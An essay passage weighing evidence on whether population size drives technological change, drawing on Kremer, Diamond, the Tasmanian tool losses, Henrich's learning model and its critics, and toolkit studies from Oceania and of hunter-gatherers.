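| American density compared with Kremer's prediction | 6 times | 28 times |

The ranking holds even with the highest estimates that Koch and colleagues list for each part of the Americas, which add up to about 158 million people, or 4.1 per square kilometre, against 4.85 in the Old World. But these estimates increase the misfit with Kremer's calibration from a factor of six to 28. His more favourable version, which has a larger starting population and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, would still be too low by a factor of about eight.

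The higher figure is very uncertain. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed*, a blog post by a historian of the ancient world, points out that estimates differ by a factor of about 20 both for Amazonia and for the United States and Canada. Koch and colleagues included all the earlier studies without judging their quality. The historian argues that this biases the result upwards, because a guess can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

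The lower figure has a more serious problem as evidence for Kremer. Book and Sword shows that McEvedy and Jones chose a low estimate for Mexico partly by comparing it with "other parts of the world at comparable levels of culture". If they used their opinion of Mexican technology to choose the population estimate, that estimate cannot be independent evidence of that technology.

Some recent archaeology supports larger numbers. Archaeology Magazine's *New Research Suggests Maya Population May Have Topped 16 Million* (2025) describes a lidar survey, which used lasers to map the ground beneath the forest. The survey team suggests that the Maya Lowlands alone may have held more than 16 million people between AD 600 and 900, which exceeds Kremer's figure for both continents in 1500.

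Population density in 1492 may understate what American technology could support. A study of more than 60,000 radiocarbon dates found that North America's population peaked around 1150 and then fell, according to Archaeology Magazine's *How Many People Lived in North America Before the Arrival of Europeans?* (2025).

Kremer's figure for Australia, 200,000 people, is also at the low end. A population of one million would raise Australia's density to 0.13 per square kilometre, about four times his prediction but still well below either figure for the Americas.

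### Sub-Saharan Africa and New Guinea

The economist Javier Birchenall looked for a comparison in which geography differs less. His preliminary draft, *Population and Technology* (2007), compares sub-Saharan Africa with South and Central America. Both regions cross the equator, run mainly north to south and had few species suitable for farming. The Sahara also limited sub-Saharan Africa's contact with Eurasia, though trade and crops got through.

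Sub-Saharan Africa and South and Central America each had about 7 million people in 400 BC, according to one of the two sets of estimates that Birchenall used. By 1500, that set gives sub-Saharan Africa 78 million and South and Central America 39 million, while McEvedy and Jones give 38 million and 13 million. If population drives technology, sub-Saharan Africa should have been ahead, but Birchenall uses cities as the measure and argues that it was behind. In the year 800, sub-Saharan Africa had five cities with more than 20,000 people, and South and Central America had ten.

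Birchenall's table weakens this argument for later dates. By 1500 it lists 24 such cities in sub-Saharan Africa and 16 in South and Central America, with six above 40,000 in each. The Americas remain ahead only if we exclude African cities in areas with strong outside influence, which leaves eight in Africa. Birchenall also found no evidence of large empires south of the Sahara, but this overlooks Mali and Songhai. Cities are only one measure, and Africans smelted iron while Americans did not. Comin and colleagues give sub-Saharan Africa a score of about 0.30, roughly twice the American average. Some of that lead probably came from contact with Eurasia, so it doesn't clearly support the population account either.

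The claim that Africa had more people is also doubtful now. Koch and colleagues estimate that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas. If about 5 million of them lived in North America, the rest of the Americas had about 55 million, which is near the middle of the range for sub-Saharan Africa. The two populations may therefore have differed too little to provide a test.

Birchenall's other evidence concerns the period before farming. Larger populations accumulate more mutations and lose fewer of them by chance. In the simple model that Birchenall uses, genetic diversity settles at

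H = 2μN / (1 + 2μN)

where μ is the mutation rate and N is the number of people who breed. African populations are the most diverse. One estimate based on such data implies that 73 of every 100 people lived in Africa before farming began, 18 in Europe and 9 in East Asia. Yet farming started in the Near East, and Birchenall dates its beginning in sub-Saharan Africa to only 4,000 years ago, later than anywhere else on the list.

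This favours geography, but less strongly than it first appears. Olsson and Hibbs date African farming about 2,000 years earlier, before all three of Diamond's dates for the start of farming in the Americas. Genetic diversity also depends on a population's age and past bottlenecks. The small groups that left Africa carried only part of its diversity, so their descendants could have become numerous long before their genetic diversity rose to match.

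New Guinea does not fit either account well. It was joined to Australia until the seas rose, and it has only about a tenth of Australia's area. Its highlanders were growing crops such as taro and bananas by about 7,000 years ago, while Australians, as Birchenall notes, traded with New Guinea but remained hunter-gatherers. Farming therefore began first on the smaller landmass, contrary to what its size would suggest. The highlanders also did not rely on heavy-seeded grasses or large domesticated mammals, which were the basis of the species index. The wet highlands suited gardening better than most of Australia did, so geography in a broader sense may still explain the difference.

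### Evidence that would favour one explanation

Estimates that Birchenall compiled show the population of the Americas growing faster than the Old World's before 1500. In one series, the rest of the world had 18 times as many people as the Americas in 400 BC and 10 times as many in 1500. In the figures from McEvedy and Jones, the multiple fell from 38 in the year 1 to 29 in 1500. If the number of inventors drove the technological gap between the Old World and the Americas, the multiple should have risen steadily.

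This trend fits a geographical head start followed by some catching up better than it fits divergence. But estimates of the American population two thousand years ago are even more speculative than those for 1492, so the trend counts against the population account without refuting it.

The origin of farming in the Near East also supports the geographic explanation, because the region is a small part of the Old World but had an unusual concentration of grasses and animals suited to farming. Population is a more plausible explanation for later inventions that did not depend on local species, such as printing and the compass. Showing that population mattered for these would require a populous region with species poorly suited to farming that moved ahead of a less populous region with better ones, and none of the three continents is such a case.

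Events after 1500 rule out one version of the geographical explanation, that climate and the shape of a continent are permanent barriers to advanced technology. The present-day United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest technology scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries, although settlers could not bring their climate or the shape of their continent with them. To account for migration, Comin and colleagues rescored each country according to where its present inhabitants' ancestors had lived. Technology in 1500 could then account for 50 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per person, up from 18 percent. Settlers brought crops, animals, ideas and institutions all at once, so their success does not help decide between Diamond's explanation and Kremer's.

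The comparison of the three continents therefore supports the claim that something associated with size gave larger isolated regions an advantage. It is not enough to determine how much of that advantage came from having more inventors, or to estimate λ or θ reliably. A better test would compare populations that began with the same tools and similar plants and animals but differed greatly in size.

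## Tasmania and Flinders Island: technology lost in small populations

Tasmania and the part of mainland Australia that faces it come close to this comparison. People walked to Tasmania about 35,000 years ago, when the sea was lower and Bass Strait was dry land. They presumably had the same tools as their neighbours to the north, and the two coasts have similar plants and animals. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich writes that the sea first cut the land bridge between 13,500 and 12,000 years ago, leaving a crossing of about 60 kilometres. Over the next 6,000 to 7,000 years, the rising sea widened the strait to about 200 kilometres and shrank the land on the Tasmanian side from 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres.

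There is no sign that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived, the first in 1642. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Diamond (1993) calls this the longest isolation in human history. Tasmania then had about 4,000 or 5,000 people in about nine tribes, while the mainland had at least 300,000 in hundreds of tribes.

British settlers began to arrive in 1803 and killed or drove out most Aboriginal Tasmanians within three decades. Aboriginal Tasmanians live in the state today, although many people came to believe that the last of them was Truganini, who died in 1876. Families descended from Aboriginal women and European sealers were living on the islands of Bass Strait when she died. This history also affects the evidence, because much of the written record of Tasmanian tools comes from the journals of George Augustus Robinson, whom the colony paid to round up the survivors.

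### What people stopped doing and what they began

Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, a site that the archaeologist Rhys Jones studied, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools about 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none, although estimates of the date vary by several centuries. Some of the older tools resemble the awls and needles that mainlanders used to sew skin cloaks, and the wear on them suggests a similar use. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins and rubbed grease and ochre on their bodies against the cold. Henrich suspects from this that warm clothing disappeared along with the tools.

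Fish bones are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, and Jones estimated that fish supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate in that period. The bones then become rarer, and from about 3,800 years ago there are none anywhere on the island. People on the mainland coast never stopped fishing, but European sailors later wrote that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust.

Some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians ever fished. Everett Bassett argued in 2004 that the fish bones at Tasmanian sites may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, because the sizes and species match what seals eat. Henrich answers that seal bones continue through the later layers but fish bones do not.

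The claim that Tasmanians could not make fire is out of date. Diamond wrote that most archaeologists believed it, and that Tasmanians whose firebrands went out had to relight them from a neighbour's. In 2002 Beth Gott re-examined the sources in an article subtitled "Absence of Evidence is Not Evidence". Henrich accepts that at least some groups probably could make fire when Europeans arrived.

Tasmanians lacked many other mainland tools, but they may never have had them. Small, fine stone tools of a new style became widespread on the mainland about 5,000 years ago, and dingoes arrived there only about 3,500 years ago, both long after the land bridge had flooded. The oldest surviving boomerang is about 10,000 years old, so it is unclear whether the first Tasmanians had boomerangs. The missing tools that Kremer cites show that mainlanders had a wider range of tools, but they are not evidence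 of decline in Tasmania.

Aboriginal Tasmanians also began doing new things around the time bone tools disappeared. From about 4,000 years ago they visited islands several kilometres offshore, probably on newly invented canoe-shaped rafts made of bundled bark or rushes, and hunted the seals and seabirds there. They ate more abalone and lobster, which women dived for in cold water. They moved into uninhabited parts of the west coast and the eastern interior, and they made smaller, finer tools with stone from more distant sources. Diamond and Henrich both reject Jones's suggestion that isolation was causing a general decline, even a "slow strangulation of the mind".

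### Why settlement on Flinders Island ended

Flinders Island lies off north-eastern Tasmania, across a strait about 22 kilometres wide. People lived on its hills at least 20,000 years ago, when it was part of the land bridge. The sea isolated it about 8,500 years ago. The most recent debris the archaeologist Robin Sim found there is about 4,700 years old. Nobody was living on the island when Europeans arrived.

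The island had plenty of game, but Diamond suggests that its people were too few to withstand inbreeding, a severe drought or fighting among themselves.

Diamond estimates that Flinders Island could support about 400 people and gives its area as about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres), which matches neither of Kremer's figures for the area. Even 400 may be too high an estimate. If Tasmania had 5,000 people, an island of 1,800 square kilometres with the same average density would have had only about 130.

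Better boats might have saved the settlement by letting people leave or find partners elsewhere. But Tasmanian rafts seem to date from after the last known occupation of Flinders Island. They also became waterlogged within about 16 kilometres, even in calm seas, and the strait is usually rough. The end of settlement is good evidence that very small isolated groups are fragile, but little evidence of how productive their other tools were.

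### How a small population can lose a skill

Henrich explains the Tasmanian losses by the way people learn. Learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better.

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) illustrates this with an archery master who scores 150 on a test and trains a class of beginners. The typical student ends up scoring about 30, and the best student becomes the next master. Given the spread of scores in the example, each student has about one chance in 400 of beating the master. In a class of 1,000, two or three students should beat the master, and the best will score about 180. In a class of ten, the best will score only about 88. The larger school improves and the smaller one gets worse, even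 though their students are equally talented and learn in the same way.

In the general model, N is the number of learners, a is how far the typical learner falls short of the master (120 points in the example), and b measures how widely the learners' results vary (20 points). The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good scores.

The change in average skill over one generation has two parts. In a group of N people, the best person is ahead of the average by

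b · ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Copying that person would raise everyone by this amount if the copies were perfect. In fact the average copy differs from the original by

−a + 0.577b

The 0.577b is there because the few very good results pull the average above the typical result. Adding the two parts gives

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The average falls whenever N is below

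N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The threshold is about 1,670 learners when a/b is 8 and about 4,550 when it is 9. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

These numbers cover only the people who could learn a given craft. Henrich starts with 4,000 Tasmanians, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and leaves out children, which gives 1,000 learners for each craft. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduces this to 800. On the same assumptions, a skill with a ratio of 8 needs a total population of about 6,700 to 8,400, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 18,000 to 23,000.

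The table gives the change in average skill per generation, as a multiple of b.

| Learners | Easier skill (a/b = 5) | Hard skill (a/b = 8) | Harder skill (a/b = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | +4.8 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

If the flooding of the land bridge cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 would stop improving and start to decline. The easier skill would keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich uses this difference to explain why stone tools got better while bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why a lost craft might not return. Someone could reinvent it, but with so few learners, nobody would be likely to copy it well enough to keep it going.

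The timing is harder to explain. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8, the model predicts that average skill falls by the gap between a master and a typical learner in only about 16 generations, or 400 years. But bone tools lasted more than 8,000 years after the first break in the land bridge, and their decline at Rocky Cape took thousands of years. The model can match this only if bone tools were barely too hard for the population to sustain, or if the number of learners shrank very gradually.

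### Slow progress compared with outright loss

In Kremer's simple model, a small population improves its technology very slowly but never loses any, so Tasmanians would have kept every tool they had when the sea rose and slowly added more. In Henrich's model, a population that is too small loses skills it already had, so a gap between two regions could grow because the larger one moves ahead, because the smaller one falls back, or both.

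The models also differ on how much size helps populations that are already large. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology in Kremer's model. In Henrich's, each doubling adds the same amount, 0.69b, whether the number of learners rises from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Each extra person therefore adds less as the population grows, but this result can't be converted into a value of λ because skill in Henrich's model has no fixed unit.

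People can also lose technology without any failure of copying. Diamond suggests that Tasmanians may have given up fish and bone tools in stages, because of taboos. Some Pacific islanders made a similar choice when they killed all their pigs, but they later bought more from other islands. Tasmanians had no neighbours who could reteach them a practice once everyone who knew it had died. On this account, isolation made the losses permanent, and the number of separate communities mattered more than the number of learners, because a practice that one community drops may survive in another.

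A craft that only a few people practise could also disappear by chance. Henrich doubts that this explains Tasmania's losses, because people would probably have reinvented something as useful as warm clothing, and random losses would not be concentrated among the most difficult crafts.

Other island populations may also have lost technology. Early in the twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that people in the Torres Islands, in northern Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo catamarans, although their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. On the nearby Banks Islands, people had stopped making canoes and then gradually begun again. Henrich concedes that Rivers's evidence is too thin to favour any particular explanation.

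### Who learns from whom

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that learners could not all find and copy the single best person on the island. Henrich replied that assuming they could makes his conclusion harder to reach, because a population loses skills more easily when learners choose worse teachers.

Read also doubted that Tasmania's bands were in close enough contact to form one pool of learners. Henrich pointed out that after Europeans brought dogs, hunting with them spread quickly across the island, and that people used fine stone from a quarry 80 kilometres away. This is reasonable evidence of contact within Tasmania. But the model also requires that people shared skills with the mainland before the flooding, and Henrich's evidence for that is mainly how widely skills spread among other hunter-gatherers.

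The philosopher Krist Vaesen tested the assumptions mathematically in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). He replaced the lopsided distribution of skill with an ordinary bell curve, in which exceptional results are rarer. Small populations still lost skills, but it took a larger fall in population to cause the same loss.

Vaesen also found that the model explains progress much less well than loss, because it assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. That assumption makes skills harder to lose and easier to improve. Adam Powell and colleagues built a related model to explain why Stone Age technology became more complex. When learners in that model copied people at random or followed the majority, population size no longer mattered. Henrich's model could therefore be right about Tasmania without showing that the Old World advanced faster because it had more people.

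Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader critique in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They cited studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If people learned only from their parents, a larger population would have no advantage, because nobody would benefit from an exceptional person in another family.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is clearly more skilled. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. Henrich and colleagues added that laboratory experiments support the effect of group size, though other experiments do not.

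The original model already allowed for parents. If a proportion p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, then

change in average skill = p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

Learning from parents slows both gains and losses but doesn't change the threshold. This equation holds only if children are on average as skilled as the parents they copy. It would be odd if people fell far short when copying the best archer but not when copying an average parent. If they fall short in both cases, skills are easier to lose and harder to improve, so the thresholds of 1,670 and 4,550 learners would be too low.

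Vaesen and colleagues also argue that people can respond to a loss of skill, for example by practising more. A group whose daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90 could accept this, particularly if it has fewer people to feed, or rely more on other food. Henrich assumes that such a group would switch to simpler equipment. The equation includes none of these responses. With a and b fixed, a skill that begins to decline keeps declining forever, which cannot be literally true. In the archery school with ten students, the typical student of the second master would score below zero.

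### What counts as a complex skill

In Henrich's model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead uses the economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which complexity depends on how strongly the parts of something affect one another. For example, a better way of preparing a stone may be useless unless the toolmaker also changes the angle of the blow.

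One simulation study compared populations of 10 and 500 people over 100 generations. Each person copied a technique made up of several elements, with occasional errors, and was more likely to copy someone whose technique worked well. The larger population did better when the elements were few and mostly independent. As the elements became more numerous or more closely connected, it still tended to contain the best individual technique, but it lost its consistent advantage in cumulative improvement. People with the best techniques stood out less, so fewer learners copied them, and small copying errors were more likely to ruin a technique that had worked.

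Henrich and colleagues reply that the original model is about how skilled people are, and that researchers bring in complexity, such as the number of parts in a tool, only when they need something to measure. That is a fair defence of the model, but the model is still hard to apply. Whether a larger population helps depends partly on how easily learners can recognise a better method and whether they can copy it intact.

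### Small populations with elaborate tools

Read cited small populations with elaborate tools as evidence against the model. He also argued that climate differences could explain why Tasmanians had simpler tools than people in Victoria, across the strait.

Henrich responded by scoring how elaborate hunter-gatherer societies' equipment for getting food was. He took the most elaborate item in each of four categories, such as weapons and unattended traps, and added up their parts. A climate index based on the strength and seasonality of sunlight explained half of the variation in the scores, with more elaborate equipment in colder places. Diet and the distance people moved each year explained no significant additional variation.

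| Society | Actual score | Score predicted from climate | Outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | 7 | 27.4 | None for about 10,000 years |
| Tiwi, on islands north of Australia | 6 | 14.6 | Very little |
| Yahgan, in Tierra del Fuego | 23 | 35 | Limited |

Henrich argues that the Tiwi, whom Read had described as an exception, support the model, because they were isolated and had simpler tools than their climate would suggest. People on Groote Eylandt, another island off northern Australia, kept in touch with the mainland and had tools about as complex as predicted. Henrich also found that Read had changed Tasmania's value on the climate index from 12.62 to 19.12, which made it appear tropical, without making the same adjustment for other societies.

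The Andaman Islands in the Bay of Bengal are a harder case. Their people had more elaborate tools than the climate predicts. Henrich attributes this to possible contact with Asia but admits that the evidence is slight. Researchers can explain away almost any exception if they estimate a society's outside contact only after seeing its tool score. The score also leaves out everything unrelated to getting food, including baskets, clothing and shelters.

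### Whether the changes suited the climate and food supply

Several archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians dropped tools and foods that were no longer worth the effort. Harry Allen suggested that seals and young seabirds were better food than fish in a cold climate because they contain more fat. Ron Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre protected people from cold, wet weather better than clothing did.

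Henrich tests this view by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is about ten degrees of latitude further south and has a similarly cold, windy coast. Like the Tasmanians, its people hunted seals and birds and covered themselves with grease. But they continued to fish, and they made barbed spears, bone-tipped arrows, nets and sewn skin clothing. Making one bone-tipped arrow took 14 steps and seven tools. The population was at least twice Tasmania's and was in contact with larger groups to the north.

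This is good evidence that a cold coast does not by itself lead people to give up fishing or sewing, but it does not show that giving them up left Tasmanians worse off. The rafts appeared at about the time fish bones disappeared, and they gave some tribes access to new colonies of seals and seabirds, which fits the idea that people switched to better food. Diamond objects that Tasmanians went on eating shellfish, which, like fish, are low in fat. People French explorers met in the south-east in 1802 also ate no fish, even though they lived mainly on shellfish and lobster, without seals or seabirds. A change in food supply may therefore explain why some groups stopped fishing, but it does not easily explain why all of them did.

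### Whether technology became simpler overall

The most direct challenge to Henrich's account is that Tasmanian technology may not have declined overall. Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the archaeology and concluded that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were fairly easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Afterwards, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters, bark canoes and some stone tools that required more skill. They also mined and traded ochre, made shell necklaces, and passed on a large body of songs, dances and stories.

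This is a serious problem for the model, which predicts that the hardest skills should disappear first. One possible answer is that the difficult skill was sewing fitted clothing, and the bone tools disappeared because people no longer needed them. But that assumes the tools were used for sewing, which is uncertain. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on this case. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, accept the review's conclusion that complexity did not fall.

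Even if Tasmanian technology did not decline generally, mainlanders had far more kinds of tools. Tasmanians had about two dozen types of object, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Kremer's model, in which smaller populations invent more slowly, could account for much of that difference. But the mainland was less isolated than Kremer assumes. As Diamond points out, dogs reached Australia by sea, people in the north-east traded with New Guinea, and Indonesian fishermen visited the north coast for centuries. The mainland therefore had both more inventors than Tasmania and access to outsiders' inventions, and we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

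## Pacific islands and other small societies: population and toolkits

Anthropologists have looked at whether population size affects toolkits in dozens of smaller societies, mostly by counting the tools people used to get food. The usual method comes from Wendell Oswalt, who in the 1970s counted the tools and their parts. A sharpened digging stick has one part, while a spear made of a shaft, a point and a binding has three. The number of tools measures how varied a toolkit is, and the number of parts measures how complex it is.

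### Fishing tools in Oceania

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Two earlier tests had found no effect of population size, but they used groups on continents and had no data on contact between those groups. Island populations have clearer boundaries, and Kline and Boyd could class each society's contact with other islands as high or low. They counted only tools for fishing and gathering seafood, which all ten societies needed, so differences in environment should have mattered less than in a worldwide comparison.

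| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
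| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of population and the number of tools gives

tools = constant × population^0.27

A society with ten times as many people therefore had about 1.9 times as many kinds of tool. The average tool also had about 29 percent more parts, so the whole toolkit had about 2.4 times as many parts. Because the sample is only ten societies, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.43, so ten times the population could go with 1.3 to 2.7 times as many kinds of tool.

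The trend does not depend on Hawaii, an outlier with almost 16 times as many people as Tonga, the next largest society. Leaving Hawaii out raises the exponent to 0.34. Kline and Boyd also found that the effect remained after they accounted for the risk of food shortages and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society.

Some societies had far more or far fewer kinds of tool than their population would predict. The Trobriand Islanders had 19 rather than the predicted 31, and people on Yap had 43 rather than 27. Both had a lot of contact with other islands, so neither population nor contact explains why Yap had more than twice as many as the Trobriands.

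Contact seems to have helped in general. Four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than expected for their population, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. At the same population, high-contact societies had about 29 percent more tools than low-contact ones, roughly the increase expected from a population 2.6 times as large. But with only five societies in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

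### Farmers and herders

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar result in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a larger study of 40 farming and herding groups from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. They counted every tool for producing food, including those for irrigating fields, scaring off birds and preparing food for storage. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of tool parts, with all variables on a logarithmic scale.

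Adding rainfall and temperature, rough measures of the risk of food shortages, raised these figures only to 30 and 41 percent. Of the three variables, only population had a significant effect in either analysis.

The sample ranges from the people of Pukapuka, a small atoll in the Cook Islands, to Koreans and Vietnamese. This range makes an effect of population size easier to detect, but it also includes peoples who had exchanged crops and tools with their neighbours for thousands of years, so they did not invent everything in their toolkits themselves.

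### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of going hungry

Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly not supported an effect of population size on toolkits. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, reviewed six studies that compared population with at least one other explanation. Collard had worked on four of the six, and his study of farmers had supported an effect of population.

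| Evidence | Effect of population | Explanation the study favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkits of 20 groups worldwide | None | Risk of food shortage |
| The same 20 groups, with extra measures | None | Risk, and how much people moved |
| Toolkits of 49 groups on several continents | Disappeared after allowing for risk and movement | Risk of food shortage |
| Tools and techniques of 85 groups in western North America | None | Environmental risk |
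| Types of stone point in Texas over more than 12,000 years | None | Changes in global temperature |
| A change from nets to hooks on the Californian coast, about 950 to 700 years ago | Population density fell, but the change was fast and the hooks were new | Nets needed teamwork and no longer paid |

The archaeologist Robin Torrence proposed the explanation based on risk in 1989. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, people make specialised tools that are less likely to fail, and specialised tools tend to have more parts. In a mild place with plenty to eat, simpler tools are good enough.

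Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, points out that the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of east Greenland made complex tools although each group had only a few hundred people in contact with one another. Small populations therefore don't always have simple tools. But these cases don't show that a few hundred people could have invented those tools, because both groups descended from a much larger Arctic population and may have inherited most of their technology.

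*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) goes further and argues that all the data on hunter-gatherer tools support risk as the explanation over Henrich's model, in which small groups of learners lose difficult skills. It accepts that population and complexity can rise together under some conditions, but by a different mechanism.

Collard and colleagues suggested three reasons why farmers and hunter-gatherers might differ. Risk may matter more to people who depend on wild food. Hunter-gatherers may share information more freely, which would make up for their smaller numbers. Or population may matter only above some threshold. The largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier study had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger.

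A simpler possibility is that the effect exists among hunter-gatherers but is too small to detect. If the exponent from Oceania applies to them, doubling the population adds only about 21 percent to the number of tools. Differences in climate could easily hide an effect of that size in a sample of 20 groups with fairly similar populations.

### Who counts as part of the population

These studies mostly use census population, the number of people in a named group, but the theory concerns effective population, the number of people who share knowledge. In an appendix to their 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, Henrich and colleagues argue that the two can be completely different. One of the North American datasets treats nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. It also separates the Yurok, Karok and Hupa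 of northern California, who used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this approach to looking for a link between the population of American cities and the number of tools their residents use.

Collard and colleagues give two answers. First, the studies of farmers used the same kind of population figures and still found an effect. This is a fair point, but the farming groups differed far more in size, so errors in the figures would have obscured the pattern less.

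Their second answer is that hunter-gatherers had more complex tools where the land was less productive. Effective population could explain this only if less productive land supported more people, and the evidence is that it supports fewer. This is a good reason to think the environment has its own effect, though better figures might reveal that population has one too.

Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, argue that risk determines how much people need complex tools, while population limits how complex their tools can become. A large group in an easy environment might have simple tools because it doesn't need better ones. This is plausible, but it makes the population explanation harder to test, because a large population with few tools no longer counts against it.

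Past population size matters too. Some models that Derex and Mesoudi review imply that a shrinking population can have more tools than a larger, growing one, because the shrinking population has not yet lost what it knew and the growing one's toolkit has not yet caught up with its size.

Movement between groups can also preserve knowledge when populations shrink. In *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, Zonker, Padilla-Iglesias and Djurdjevac Conrad (2023) simulated camps in Central Africa over 120,000 years. The camps moved towards better land, invented and forgot things, and learned from other camps within reach. They could keep elaborate technology through a population collapse if they moved enough to stay in touch. The correlation between the number of camps and the complexity of their technology was only 0.27 to 0.47. The simulation assumes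 that nearby camps learn from one another, so it is evidence only that movement could have made up for small populations.

The effective population can also be smaller than the census figure. In two hunter-gatherer populations that Derex and Mesoudi discuss, a person interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex over a lifetime, compared with about 20 other males for a male chimpanzee. But 300 people is still a tiny fraction of the population of Hawaii. If each person in a large society can learn from only a small part of it, comparisons based on census figures will underestimate how much extra people would help in a fully connected population.

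### Disputes over the count and the cause

Vaesen and colleagues counted two studies in favour of a population effect, both of farming societies, and counted the six studies of hunter-gatherers as evidence against it. They concluded that the relation was at best inconsistent. Henrich and colleagues replied that three of the six used the same or very similar data and that the Californian study was not a real test. Treating those three as one and dropping the Californian study leaves three studies against the effect and two in favour. The two favourable studies are not independent either, because both include Malekula, Tikopia and Chuuk.

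Henrich and colleagues also listed eight studies they felt the critics had ignored, including work on languages and cities. Larger Polynesian populations, for example, gained new words faster, and smaller ones lost words faster. But Derex and Mesoudi, who both signed the reply, later described the evidence from languages as mixed. Languages also change in ways that make them easier to learn, so a larger population will not necessarily have more words or sounds.

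Better tools could also lead to larger populations. Irrigation tools, which the study of 40 farming and herding groups counted, let the same land feed more people. The correlation between population and tools fits Kremer's theory, in which causation runs both ways, but it can't show how much the extra people contributed to invention. An island's area would be better for estimating this than its population, because better fishing gear cannot make an island larger. But a larger island might also have more kinds of coast, which would require more kinds of gear.

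Vaesen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master techniques that nobody could learn alongside farming, hunting and building. Specialisation would produce more complex tools even without Henrich's mechanism, and neither of the favourable studies controlled for it. This is a serious objection to using those studies as support for Henrich's model. It is less of a problem for Kremer's argument, which allows for gains from specialisation.

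Evidence from Tonga bears more directly on how people learn. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bell, who followed women learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skill followed the lopsided distribution that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates made a loss of skill plausible if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact and were reconstructing it from an old piece in a museum. The study supports the assumptions about learning, but it covers only one population, so it doesn't test the effect of population size.

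### How large the effect is

Some theories predict a far larger effect than the one in Oceania. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes two advantages of size that should reinforce each other, more inventors and a lower risk of losing tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts* combines them in a model. In simplified form, N people invent kN new tools a year, where k is a constant, and lose a fraction m/N of the T tools they already have. The toolkit stops growing when gains equal losses:

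kN = (m/N) · T

T = (k/m) · N²

Ten times as many people would then have a hundred times as many tools. The number of tools that people invent by combining existing ones rises with the fourth power of population, so there would be 10,000 times as many of those. The Oceania figure of 1.9 is far below both predictions. Real societies must face limits that the model leaves out, such as having no need for another kind of fish hook or no time to learn to make one.

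In 1500 the Old World had at least 80,000 times as many people as Tasmania. The exponent of 0.27 implies that it should have had about 21 times as many kinds of tool, though given the uncertainty in the exponent, the predicted ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 135.

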